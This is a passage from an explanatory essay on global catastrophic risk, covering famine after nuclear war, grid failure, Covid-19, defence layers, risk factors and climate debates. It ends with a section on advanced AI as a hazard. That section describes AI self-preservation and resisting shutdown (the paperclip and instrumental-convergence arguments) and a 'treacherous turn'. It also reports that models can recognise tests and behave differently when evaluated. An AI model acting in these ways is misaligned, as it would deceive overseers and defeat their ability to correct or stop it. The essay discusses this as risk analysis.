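| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

In each of these wars, hunger threatens 9 to 18 times as many people as the explosions kill. The war with 250 warheads directly kills less than 1% of the population but passes the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe through famine. These figures are the clearest numerical support for the claim that a hazard's direct damage can be a small part of the total.

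In the model, the number of people without food also depends heavily on what people do. With 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people would have no food if trade stopped and farmers kept feeding half of the usual share of grain to animals. If people instead ate all of that grain, wasted no food at home and shared supplies equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone, though such equal sharing is unlikely after a nuclear war. With 150 million tonnes, 5.1 billion people would still have no food even if households wasted none.

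All of these figures depend on the amount of soot, and it is uncertain how many cities would burn, how much smoke they would produce and how much of it would rise high enough. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which studies what people could eat after such a war, notes that researchers have to rely on climate models because there are no data from a real nuclear winter. Large forest fires in Canada and Australia sent smoke into the stratosphere, which supports part of the theory. But they sent up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest war in the model would.

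### Food without modern industry

A loss of industry could reduce harvests even if nothing blocked sunlight. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) modelled a worldwide failure of electricity that left factories unable to supply farmers with fertiliser, pesticides or fuel. They suggest four possible causes: a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, coordinated cyber attacks, and a pandemic so deadly that workers stop maintaining the power grid. Large transformers take 12–24 months to build, so repairs could be slow even if some factories still worked.

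The researchers studied maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together provide 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into squares about nine kilometres across at the equator. For each crop, they estimated how yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, using a regression (a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors) to allow for climate and soil. They then used these relationships to predict yields as supplies ran out.

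In the first year, when farmers could ration their stocks of industrial supplies, yields fell by 15–37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks were gone, yields fell by 35–48%. Losses reached 75% in some places, with large declines in Europe, the Americas and parts of Asia. Most African countries lost less because their farms use fewer industrial supplies, but they could still suffer from the loss of imports.

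The model compares farms that use different amounts of fertiliser and machinery today. Farmers who have never had a tractor probably own draught animals and know how to work with them, but farmers who suddenly lose the use of a tractor may not. Moersdorf and colleagues also left out improved crop varieties for lack of data, and think this probably makes their estimate of losses too low. In Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?*, they call for better data on the missing factors and on how trade and the economy would react.

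The final yield losses are close to the 50% fall in crop calories in Xia's model with 47 million tonnes of soot. That model suggests such a harvest could feed everyone if people shared it almost perfectly, but sharing would be much harder without electricity or fuel. The losses would be more evenly spread, though. Simulations of the food trade suggest that most countries would lose 25–50% of their food imports after a loss of infrastructure, compared with 50–100% after a nuclear war that produced 37 million tonnes of soot.

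Both food models start from a disaster far larger than a blocked canal. They are evidence that food is a critical system, as Avin and colleagues claimed, and that a failure elsewhere could cause it to fail. Neither model estimates how likely the initial disaster is. The worldwide loss of electricity is an assumption, and most of the suggested causes would have to damage power grids on several continents to produce it.

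### Covid-19 as a test

Covid-19 reached almost every country within months, so it is the closest thing to a real test of these ideas. Liu, Lauta and Maas revisited their own scheme in a 2020 paper on what researchers could learn from the pandemic about existential risk.

Avin's classification describes the pandemic well, but the description is not much of a prediction because the same entries would fit almost any new respiratory disease. Liu's scheme is more specific because it suggests that poor coordination and public distrust would make the damage worse.

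There is good evidence that governments coordinated poorly. They already had a legally binding agreement for such emergencies, the International Health Regulations. Sundaram and Mani report that many countries applied the rules only in part, did not know them well enough or deliberately ignored them, and that nobody enforced them. The World Health Organization could declare an emergency, but its recommendations to governments were not binding. Countries largely decided for themselves on masks, schools and borders.

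The evidence on distrust comes from comparisons between countries. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 documents on what makes places resilient to global catastrophes. In one study it cites, low corruption, trust in government and trust in other people were key predictors of how countries fared early in the pandemic. In another, more democratic island nations controlled their borders more effectively and had fewer deaths. Elsewhere, places with lower income inequality had fewer excess deaths and smaller initial falls in output.

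These studies measured real outcomes in many societies facing the same virus, so they are some of the best evidence that vulnerability matters. But their findings are correlations. A country with a trusted government may also have better hospitals, and it is hard to separate their effects. The studies also address why some places did worse than others, but not whether the whole world could collapse.

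Covid-19 did not bring the world close to collapse. Even by the higher estimates, it killed only about 0.26% of humanity. Power and food supplies kept working in most places, and scientists developed vaccines at record speed. This is evidence against the view that a moderate shock would probably bring down the global system.

The world's recovery from the pandemic is strong evidence against the claim that such a shock would cause collapse, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it occasionally might. Suppose someone thought before the pandemic that the world was equally likely to be fragile or robust, and that a robust world would certainly survive. If a fragile world had a 50% chance of collapsing, the world's survival should lower the probability that it is fragile from 50% to 33%. If a fragile world had only a 2% chance of collapsing, the probability should fall only to 49.5%.

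The pandemic may have left the world weaker, for example by increasing inequality and debt, so the next shock may do more damage. Defenders of the system-centred view could make this argument, but the view can't be tested if collapse would confirm it and recovery only means that collapse has been postponed. Researchers would need to say in advance which systems they expect to fail, after how large a shock, and how quickly people could repair them. The classifications don't include such predictions. A much deadlier virus could also keep enough essential workers at home to shut down the power supply, which Covid-19 never did.

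### What policymakers have taken up

Some of these ideas have reached the United Nations. *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, the 2023 report for the UN disaster-reduction office, began with 302 hazards that the UN and its scientific partners had catalogued. According to *What could go wrong?*, Stauffer and colleagues picked ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe, using a literature review, a survey of experts and further consultations.

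The ten hazards include pandemics and nuclear weapons, along with less familiar ones such as harmful algal blooms and infrastructure disruption. The report treats climate change and AI separately, as drivers that affect many hazards. It also lists features that make a hazard more likely to escalate, including the ability to spread by itself, affect several systems and undermine trust. This is close to the Cambridge approach, but the selection is based on expert judgement, not on measurements of how often each hazard escalates.

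The review by Sundaram and Mani came out of the same collaboration. The UN office and the International Science Council commissioned it to help prepare the 2023 work, and CSER was a partner. The commission shows that UN officials were interested in systems and vulnerabilities, but not that they reached the same conclusions independently. Sundaram and Mani describe the pinch-point paper, which Mani co-wrote, as "particularly influential".

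National policy has changed less. In 2022 the United States passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which covers risks that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", but its examples are mostly hazards, including pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. *What could go wrong?* compares the national risk assessments of five democracies and finds that all five cover pandemics and climate change but differ on rarer dangers. Switzerland's assessment is the most thorough. Britain's covers most of the main hazards but leaves out asteroids.

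One of the best examples of international coordination is also organised around a single hazard. In late 2024, astronomers discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that seemed to have more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, the agreed threshold for the International Asteroid Warning Network to act. Its members shared information with governments and organised more observations, which ruled out the danger by April 2025. A clear threshold and a small group of experts made this possible. An equivalent is hard to imagine for the global food system, where nobody has agreed on what to measure or when to act.

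More recent publications mix the two approaches. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) still numbers each danger separately, but its chapter on climate change ("Risk 1") describes how failing crops, displaced people and damaged ecosystems could affect one another. Jehn and colleagues go further and look for qualities that protect a place against several hazards, such as good government, local food production and decentralised infrastructure. They recommend more investment in food security, better national risk assessments and international agreements on how to respond.

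Some of these qualities conflict. Isolation makes it easier for an island to keep out a virus, but the island may run short of fuel or medicine if trade stops. Jehn and colleagues found no place that is resilient to every catastrophe they considered. Australia did best overall, but its people would still need trade and cooperation. The ranking is only a rough guide, because a factor counted even if the literature mentioned it only once, and the researchers inferred some countries' strengths themselves.

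### The distance from a moderate shock to extinction

These studies show that disruption can spread between systems and that indirect losses can be much larger than direct ones. None of them shows how a moderate shock could lead to human extinction. The pinch-point study follows the effects of a moderate eruption only as far as economic losses. The famine model projects billions of deaths, but they result from a nuclear war rather than a moderate shock. Even in that model's worst case, about a billion people survive the explosions and the first two years of hunger.

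ÓhÉigeartaigh warns that a second disaster could strike people whom the first has already weakened. To test that possibility, researchers would have to model several failures together and follow the survivors for much longer than two years. Neither food model does this. Xia's leaves out the loss of fertiliser and fuel, and Moersdorf's leaves out the loss of sunlight, although a large nuclear war could cause both.

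## Defence layers, risk factors and the dispute over priorities

Studies of eruptions and famines cover catastrophes far less severe than extinction. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, covers the whole path from the first event to the last death and examines what would normally stop a catastrophe at each stage. These defences depend on the state of society as well as on the hazard, so Oxford researchers had also moved beyond lists of hazards. They disagree with Cambridge mainly about how much vulnerability matters and what to work on first.

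### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening. Response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe. Resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and eventually recover. Humanity goes extinct only if all three fail, so each extinction risk has three labels, one for how it defeats each layer.

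The label for origin depends on how many people cause the catastrophe and what they know. Nobody causes a natural one. If a small group causes it, the risk is "unseen" when they do not foresee the harm, an "accident" when they foresee it without intending it, and "malicious" when they intend it. The equivalents for large groups are "latent", "commons" and "conflict". Burning fossil fuels was a latent risk for decades, until scientists understood its effect on the climate. It then became more of a commons risk, in which people know about the damage but fail to act together to stop it. (Arnscheidt and colleagues use "latent" differently, as in the case of termination shock.)

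The scaling label describes how the damage becomes global. A "large" risk, such as an asteroid impact, is global almost at once, which leaves no time to respond. A "leverage" risk grows in a few big steps, often because somebody has concentrated power, as with nuclear weapons that a few people can launch. A "cascading" risk, such as an epidemic, grows in many smaller steps, so people have more chances to stop it, especially early on.

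The endgame is how the catastrophe drives the species extinct. The catastrophe might be everywhere at once ("ubiquity"), travel with people ("vector") or involve someone who sets out to reach every survivor ("agency"). It can also kill indirectly, by ruining the environment that people need ("habitat") or by removing an ability they need in the long run ("capability"). A permanent collapse belongs in the capability class if a later disaster kills the weakened survivors.

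| Scenario | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid impact darkens the sky | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, and a nuclear winter follows | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional war turns nuclear, and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
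| An AI system improves unexpectedly fast and kills people to protect its goals | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

The two nuclear wars involve the same weapons but call for different precautions. A more reliable warning system might prevent the first, and food that grows without sunlight might help people survive it. Leaders start the second on purpose, and its survivors need the tools and knowledge to rebuild.

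The labels also depend on what people know at the time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called the AI scenario "unseen" because they knew of no learning algorithm that could behave this way. AI developers now discuss the possibility openly, so "accident" would fit better.

The Oxford group also compared its scheme with Avin's. Avin's covers any catastrophe that threatens a large share of humanity, whereas the Oxford scheme covers only extinction, so it can be used to examine what might stop a global catastrophe from leading to extinction. Avin's group tried to survey everything that might break and listed 45 critical systems. The Oxford scheme focuses mostly on why a defence failed rather than which system broke.

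Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the two schemes complement each other, which seems right. The Oxford labels group together risks that a single measure might prevent. For example, restricting dangerous information could stop many malicious groups, whatever system they meant to attack. However, a government can infer from the label "habitat" that survivors will struggle to grow food, but it needs something like Avin's list to decide whether to store grain, grow mushrooms or protect fertiliser factories.

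### Multiplying the layers

The three layers also give a simple formula. Let c be the chance that a hazard gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. The chance of extinction from that hazard is:

> p = c · g · e

Liu and colleagues offered their product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure only as a rough guide. The multiplication in this formula is valid because g and e are conditional probabilities, each assuming that the previous layer has failed. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

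| | c | g | e | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Better prevention halves c | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Better response halves g | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Better resilience halves e | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0005 |

Halving any factor halves the risk, even though c is four times as large as e. But subtracting 0.04 from c lowers the risk by 20%, while subtracting 0.04 from e lowers it by 80%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which factor people can halve the most times with a given budget.

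A factor close to 1 may be very hard to halve. Once a large asteroid has hit, it would be almost impossible to keep the damage from becoming global, so g, the probability that it does, is nearly 1 and spending on response would achieve little. Governments should instead spend money on deflection and on secure food supplies. Where all three layers have a decent chance of working, a large budget should cover all of them, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out. A small budget may be better spent on a single layer.

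The formula does not show how to divide money between different hazards, and it leaves out interactions. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow its spread but also delay research on a treatment. The factors can also move in opposite directions. A programme that prevented only the mildest catastrophes would lower c but raise g, because the remaining catastrophes would be more severe on average.

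### Risk factors

Some conditions weaken several layers at once. A regional war might not threaten humanity directly, but it could make governments less willing to share information about a new virus, send vaccines abroad or help one another rebuild. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, like Ord, call such conditions risk factors. These factors include gradual changes, such as growing specialisation and dependence on trade, which Arnscheidt and colleagues later counted as sources of vulnerability.

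The deadliest accident in aviation history, the 1977 collision of two planes on a runway in Tenerife, is a small-scale example. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes to Tenerife that they blocked the usual taxiing routes, and aircraft had to taxi along the runway. The attack contributed to the collision by disabling the measure that would have prevented it, the use of separate taxiing routes.

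Because c, g and e are multiplied together, a risk factor that weakens every layer modestly can raise p substantially. If it raises each of them by 20%, to 0.24, 0.12 and 0.06, p rises from 0.001 to about 0.0017, an increase of 73%.

Ord took his way of measuring risk factors from public health, where researchers divide deaths by disease but also ask how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked. He estimated that perhaps a tenth of existential risk would disappear if there were no chance of a war between great powers this century. Since he put the total risk at about one in six, such wars would account for about 1.7 percentage points, 17 times his figure for nuclear war as a direct cause. Most of their contribution would therefore come through other hazards, for example if rival states rushed to build new weapons.

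Contributions measured this way need not add up to the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a war, a food shortage and a new virus all occur. Removing any one of them removes all of the risk, so each accounts for 100% of it. This is no reason to distrust the method, but a table of risk factors cannot work like Ord's table of hazards, where the rows are supposed to add up.

General measures look much less attractive if one hazard is both likely and unstoppable. Suppose ten hazards each have the starting figures in the table, which gives them a combined extinction risk of about 1%. An eleventh has a 10% chance of occurring, and its g and e are both 1, so nobody survives it. A resilience programme that halves e for the first ten hazards removes half a percentage point of risk, the same reduction as lowering the chance of the eleventh from 10% to 9.5%.

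This argument applies to food reserves and refuges, but not to every general measure. If the same risk factor made each layer 20% more likely to fail, the combined risk from the ten ordinary hazards would rise from 1% to about 1.7%. For the eleventh, g and e cannot rise, but c would rise from 10% to 12%, so most of the extra risk would come from this dominant hazard. Someone who worries mainly about one deadly technology therefore still has a strong reason to prevent a great-power war, if such a war would make people more likely to build that technology carelessly.

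### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Vulnerability has another meaning in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Its main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough.

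Soon any inventive science student could have destroyed a city. Governments might have tried to close physics departments, but somebody would have leaked the secret or rediscovered it. Governments could also have confiscated glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would have remained everywhere. In Bostrom's more hopeful version of the story, people abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance, without glass or electricity.

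The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

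Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom chose this threshold, which falls short of extinction, because harm on that scale seemed bad enough to justify considering drastic remedies, such as much more surveillance or stronger global government.

The hypothesis could also come true without cheap weapons. A technology might give an advantage to whichever state attacked first. Millions of people might each have a reason to do a little damage, and the combined damage could be disastrous, as in a much worse version of global warming. Scientists might set off a catastrophe they had no reason to expect.

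Liu and colleagues might call a single variety of wheat or a fragile power grid a vulnerability, whereas Bostrom applies the term to the combination of a technology with the way the world governs itself. A country with full granaries and a sturdy grid would still be vulnerable to the glass-and-battery bomb, but reliably stopping the bomb's misuse might keep the world safe even with little food in store. In terms of the three layers, Bostrom's vulnerability is mainly a failure of prevention, while much of the Cambridge work concerns response and resilience.

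The remedies could also conflict. Worldwide surveillance would not protect the food supply, and Liu and colleagues warned that a totalitarian government could abuse it. Bostrom leaves open whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Manheim proposed the fragile world hypothesis in response, and more policing would do little about the kind of fragility he described.

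### Simple and complex approaches

By 2020, researchers at Oxford had their own accounts of weak defences and dangerous social conditions. But the argument about priorities continued, and Gideon Futerman (2022) gave one of its clearest statements in *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in Rotterdam.

Futerman contrasted two ways of studying existential risk. People who take the "simple" approach identify the most important hazards, estimate their probabilities and look for neglected, solvable problems among them. Those who take the "complex" approach assume that the world is interconnected and that nobody can fully predict its failures. They study vulnerabilities, cascades and harmful responses, and prefer exploring many possible futures to forecasting one. Futerman put Ord's work mainly in the simple group, but cited the paper on defence in depth as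 an example of the wider range of remedies that the complex approach offers.

In the talk, Futerman kept a role for the simple approach of studying one hazard at a time. He borrowed a picture from Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote both the Oxford paper on defence layers and the 2025 Cambridge paper. In this picture, risks form a network with a densely connected core and a sparse edge. The simple approach works well at the edge, where an asteroid might belong, and badly in the core. Futerman thought the question of where most of the risk lies was "probably axiomatic more than anything else". If so, more evidence would not settle the dispute, because the two sides start from different assumptions.

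In a comment on the talk, Ord agreed that both approaches were useful and thought it misguided to fight over which was right. He preferred to start with a simple model and add complexity only where it fixed an obvious fault. A simple model can produce a clear insight that others can check, whereas a complex one may mostly improve the intuitions of the person who built it. He was happy to wait for supporters of complex models to point to important results.

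Haydn Belfield, a researcher at CSER, gave an example of a problem that a government could fix but that he doubted a hazard-by-hazard analysis would have revealed. It came from Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson's work on how well island nations would cope with a range of catastrophes. New Zealand produces plenty of food but moves it by road, and it had closed its only oil refinery. If fuel imports stopped, people could go hungry even though the country had enough food.

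The refinery is a good example, though not a very complex one. Boyd and Wilson could find it by following food from farm to shop, without a theory of cascades or tipping points. The example therefore supports studying critical systems more than it supports treating the world as unpredictable.

Studying how disasters interact can also give reassuring results. Futerman studied what would happen if a nuclear war interrupted a solar geoengineering programme, the case that worried Tang and Kemp. He concluded that two interacting disasters are not always worse than one, since he thought the programme would probably moderate the war's climatic effects slightly. The returning warmth would presumably offset some of the cooling from soot.

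### Climate change as the test case

The dispute became more specific when it turned to climate change. Halstead (2022), in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, assessed the subject from the viewpoint of longtermism, the idea that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. He wrote the report as part of the research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

Halstead argued that the worst climate outcomes had become less likely. Under the policies then in place, he expected about 2.7°C of warming, with a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. Economic models that add up the damage to farming, health, coasts and energy suggested that 4°C would cost about 5% of world output. Income per person would still rise several-fold by 2100, although many people in poorer countries might be worse off than today.

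He also considered the indirect effects of climate change. He thought the most plausible way it could lead to a great-power war was by damaging harvests, which could cause civil conflict and then war between states. It might matter somewhat between India and Pakistan, or India and China, but he found it hard to see how it could be an important cause of war between the United States and either China or Russia.

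Futerman objected to the phrase "existential risk due to climate change", because a catastrophe would have many causes. Kemp (2023) similarly says that "Is climate change an existential threat?" is not a sensible question, and points out that climate change is hard to separate from other environmental damage. But Futerman was willing to estimate how much climate change adds to the overall risk, which is the same kind of quantity Ord uses for risk factors.

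| | Estimate for climate change | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Halstead, direct risk | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 | Extinction, over all time |
| Halstead, indirect risk | About 1 in 100,000, and hard to get above 1 in 1,000 | Existential catastrophe |
| Ord | 1 in 1,000 | Existential catastrophe within a century |
| Futerman | From below 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50 | Addition to overall existential risk, broadly defined |

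The ranges overlap, so Halstead and Futerman could both accept a figure of 1 in 5,000. Futerman's definition of existential risk also includes the collapse of civilisation, which makes a higher figure easier to reach. They disagree mainly about the upper end. At 1 in 50, the risk from climate change would be 20 times Ord's estimate of the direct risk from nuclear war, while at 1 in 100,000 it would be a hundredth of that estimate.

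Halstead and Futerman disagreed about several pieces of evidence. Halstead noted that hot periods and rapid warming had not coincided with ecological disaster in the past 145 million years. Futerman answered that climate change was a major factor in all five of the largest mass extinctions. Both can be true, since four of the five happened more than 145 million years ago and an asteroid contributed to the fifth.

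Futerman also doubted that economic models could reveal much about extremes, because they work best when the world stays close to its present state. Halstead had conceded that even the best models leave out climate tipping points and conflict, but he found nothing in the research on tipping points that would come close to an existential catastrophe. A model that adds up losses in working economies does not show what happens when several governments stop working. This is a real gap, but it is not in itself a reason to think the missing losses are huge.

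### The challenge to name a vulnerability

Halstead asked for an example of a cascade that would lead to catastrophe. People who prioritise AI often ask their critics to be similarly specific. They would take seriously an argument that some vulnerability is more urgent than AI, but only if the critic names the vulnerability.

In an earlier discussion of the report, Futerman sketched a scenario in which farming adapts to a warmer climate by concentrating in a few regions, and a shock hits some of them. A medium-sized economy fails. An engineered virus kills 1% of humanity during a severe drought, and countries fight over water. The Indian government falls, its successor uses a nuclear weapon in a dispute with China over a river, and markets collapse. Nobody can then afford to maintain the sea walls and irrigation that the world has come to depend on.

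He stopped before reaching extinction and said that this was probably not the most plausible scenario, only one of thousands. If a chain has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a less than 1% chance of happening. But a thousand separate chains with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each would add up to about 1%. Refuting one of them, or describing one vividly, barely changes that total. The scenario also includes an engineered virus and a nuclear weapon, so someone with a list of hazards might attribute most of the damage to those two hazards.

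Halstead replied that this style of argument "proves too much". He argued that, by ordinary economic measures, many problems do at least as much harm as climate change, including badly priced water, immigration restrictions, antibiotic resistance and poor monetary policy. If climate change adds as much as one percentage point of existential risk through cascades, these should too, and doom would be almost certain. He also asked why bad weather had not set off a global cascade in the 1920s or in 1980, when the world was poorer and less able to adapt.

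The objection has some force, but "almost certain" is an exaggeration. Halstead named eleven such problems. If each independently carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 10%. Reaching 95% would take around 300 such problems. Many of the contributions would also overlap, since one catastrophe can depend on several problems at once.

The absence of such a cascade so far is also weak evidence. Futerman gave the example of a 5% chance per century, and the world economy has been highly connected for much less than a century. At that rate, the chance of a cascade in forty years is about 2%, so almost everybody should expect forty years without one. Such a period does count against the view that the world is so fragile that an ordinary drought could make it collapse.

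So far the refinery is a better answer to the challenge than the scenario. It is a specific weakness with a known remedy, and nobody has to predict which disaster will cut off the fuel. But it is local to one country of about five million people. To justify moving money away from work on AI or engineered viruses, someone would have to identify an equally clear weakness in the global system and show that fixing it would prevent a comparable amount of harm.

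Futerman's more basic answer was that such comparisons require more knowledge than anyone has. He thought that ruling something out as a contributor to existential risk required stronger evidence than calling it a plausible one. He wanted funders to support a variety of methods, including some they expected to fail, but admitted he did not know how to reconcile this with the need to set priorities. A foundation that can fund only ten projects still has to choose among a hundred plausible contributors to risk, and it will use some ranking to do so, even if nobody writes it down.

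### What the choice of priorities depends on

People disagree about priorities partly because they are trying to prevent different outcomes. The hazard in the earlier table has a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe and a 5% chance of turning that catastrophe into extinction. Suppose a second hazard has only a 0.2% chance of causing a global catastrophe, but a 90% chance of then killing everyone. It is nearly twice as likely as the first to cause extinction, but a tenth as likely to cause a global catastrophe. Someone who wants to prevent extinction should therefore worry more about the second hazard, while the first should be a far greater concern if the aim is to prevent mass death.

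Climate change shows the same difference. Ord thought it had something like a 1% chance of causing a deep collapse of civilisation, ten times his figure for existential catastrophe. The second figure is lower because he expected civilisation to recover eventually in most cases. He also considered climate change more important as a risk factor than as a direct cause, so his view is closer to Futerman's than the figure in his table suggests.

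Another question is whether rough estimates of indirect effects are better than none. Halstead found these effects extremely hard to quantify but built a model anyway. He argued that people who avoid numbers still make judgements about what matters, and that others can at least see where they disagree when those judgements are expressed in numbers. He accepted that numbers can look more precise than they are and can influence readers even when the model is bad.

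This seems right as long as the model shows its full range of uncertainty. A wide range can change a decision even when the best guess is low. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to Futerman's highest figure, two percentage points, and otherwise thinks climate change adds almost nothing. Climate change then adds 0.2 points on average, twice Ord's direct risk from nuclear war. But this result comes almost entirely from the 10%, which nobody knows how to check. The same method would make many other poorly understood problems look urgent.

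A large source of risk can also be a poor place to spend money. A programme that removed only a thousandth of the 1.7 percentage points of risk that Ord attributed to great-power war would achieve less than one that removed a twentieth of the 0.1 points he attributed to nuclear war. Halstead argued that people who want to prevent such a war should work directly on relations between the countries concerned, not on climate change. He was also asking what one more person or dollar could achieve when society already spent about a trillion dollars on climate change and very little on some other dangers, which is a different question from how a government should divide its entire budget.

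Fixing vulnerabilities may score well on this test when the repair is cheap. A fuel reserve or a spare transformer, for example, requires no agreement between rival powers. Replacing the economic incentives for fragility would be much harder, and nobody has shown how to do it at a known cost.

The answer also depends heavily on whether one hazard dominates the rest. Halstead expects hazards with greater direct risks to have greater indirect effects, which would strengthen the case for working on the biggest hazards. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but great-power war is an exception on Ord's figures, since most of the risk it contributes is indirect. If no hazard is much greater than the others, repairing shared weaknesses can reduce many risks at once. But general resilience will do little against a hazard that is likely, spreads before anyone can respond and leaves no survivors. If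 there is such a hazard, and advanced AI is the main candidate, prevention should come first.

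## Advanced AI as a hazard in its own right

Many AI safety researchers, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, think that advanced AI is a hazard in its own right. They expect that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could defeat a well-run society almost as easily as a fragile one. Their argument is therefore mostly about how developers build AI systems and what those systems could do, rather than about harvests, trade or power grids.

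### From Oxford to Berkeley

Bostrom gave the argument its best-known academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarises the two theses behind it. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so an extremely intelligent system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

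Bostrom's paperclip example, which he had already used in 2003, combines the two. Somebody gives a superintelligence the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It kills people without malice, because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain material for more paperclips. In a similar story, credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine takes over the Earth's resources, again without malice, to build computers that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics.

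The examples show how a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous, but not that anyone is likely to build such a machine. That depends on which goals training produces, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley have made the strongest claims about this. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, all of humanity will die. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) makes the same case more briefly and reports that the institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments soon intervene aggressively.

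The case for treating advanced AI as a hazard in its own right depends on four premises: AI can come to exceed human abilities, present training does not reliably set its goals, most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and resist interference, and a sufficiently capable system could overcome human opposition.

### Whether AI can exceed human abilities

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) points out that computers don't share the limits of the human brain, which has to fit inside a skull, runs on about 20 watts, and has neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, which went from no knowledge of the board game Go to outplaying every human in three days. MIRI also expects AI to speed up AI research, which could make progress beyond the human level very fast.

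AI has since gone far beyond board games. At the 2025 ICPC, the top programming contest for university students, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems and the best human team solved eleven, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

Programming contest problems suit AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. No similar check exists for a plan to deceive a government, so success in programming doesn't show that AI will soon be equally good at politics or war. But that success makes it hard to argue that AI must stop at the human level.

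### Whether training fixes an AI system's goals

MIRI describes modern AI systems as "grown" rather than designed. Developers choose the data and the learning algorithm, and the algorithm adjusts a huge number of internal values until the system's behaviour scores well. Nobody writes the system's goals by hand or can yet reliably read them from the finished system. This creates two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue. Inner alignment, which MIRI considers more fundamental, is the problem of getting the system to adopt that goal.

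Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difficulty in an online supplement to their book. Suppose developers train an AI system to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer red barns, bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner. All of these preferences produce a red barn during training, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a more capable system with more choices.

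Their main evidence that this happens is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to reproduce, yet few people donate to sperm and egg banks, which could give them hundreds of descendants. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, doubts that the analogy is close. Natural selection could not have made people directly want to spread their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept of genes. AI systems will plausibly have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, so developers can train for those directly. Carlsmith accepts that a system could still understand honesty without being motivated by it.

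Experiments give some support to each side. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained the company's older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. That counts against the idea that training can only teach a model to behave well in familiar situations. However, when the researchers trained models on cases like those in the test, the models improved on the test but not in separate audits, as one would expect from the barn example.

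Tests are also hard to interpret. MIRI compares them to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching that person play a board game. Bostrom had warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested. A model might behave well in a test because it has good goals or because it has recognised the test, and its score isn't enough to tell which.

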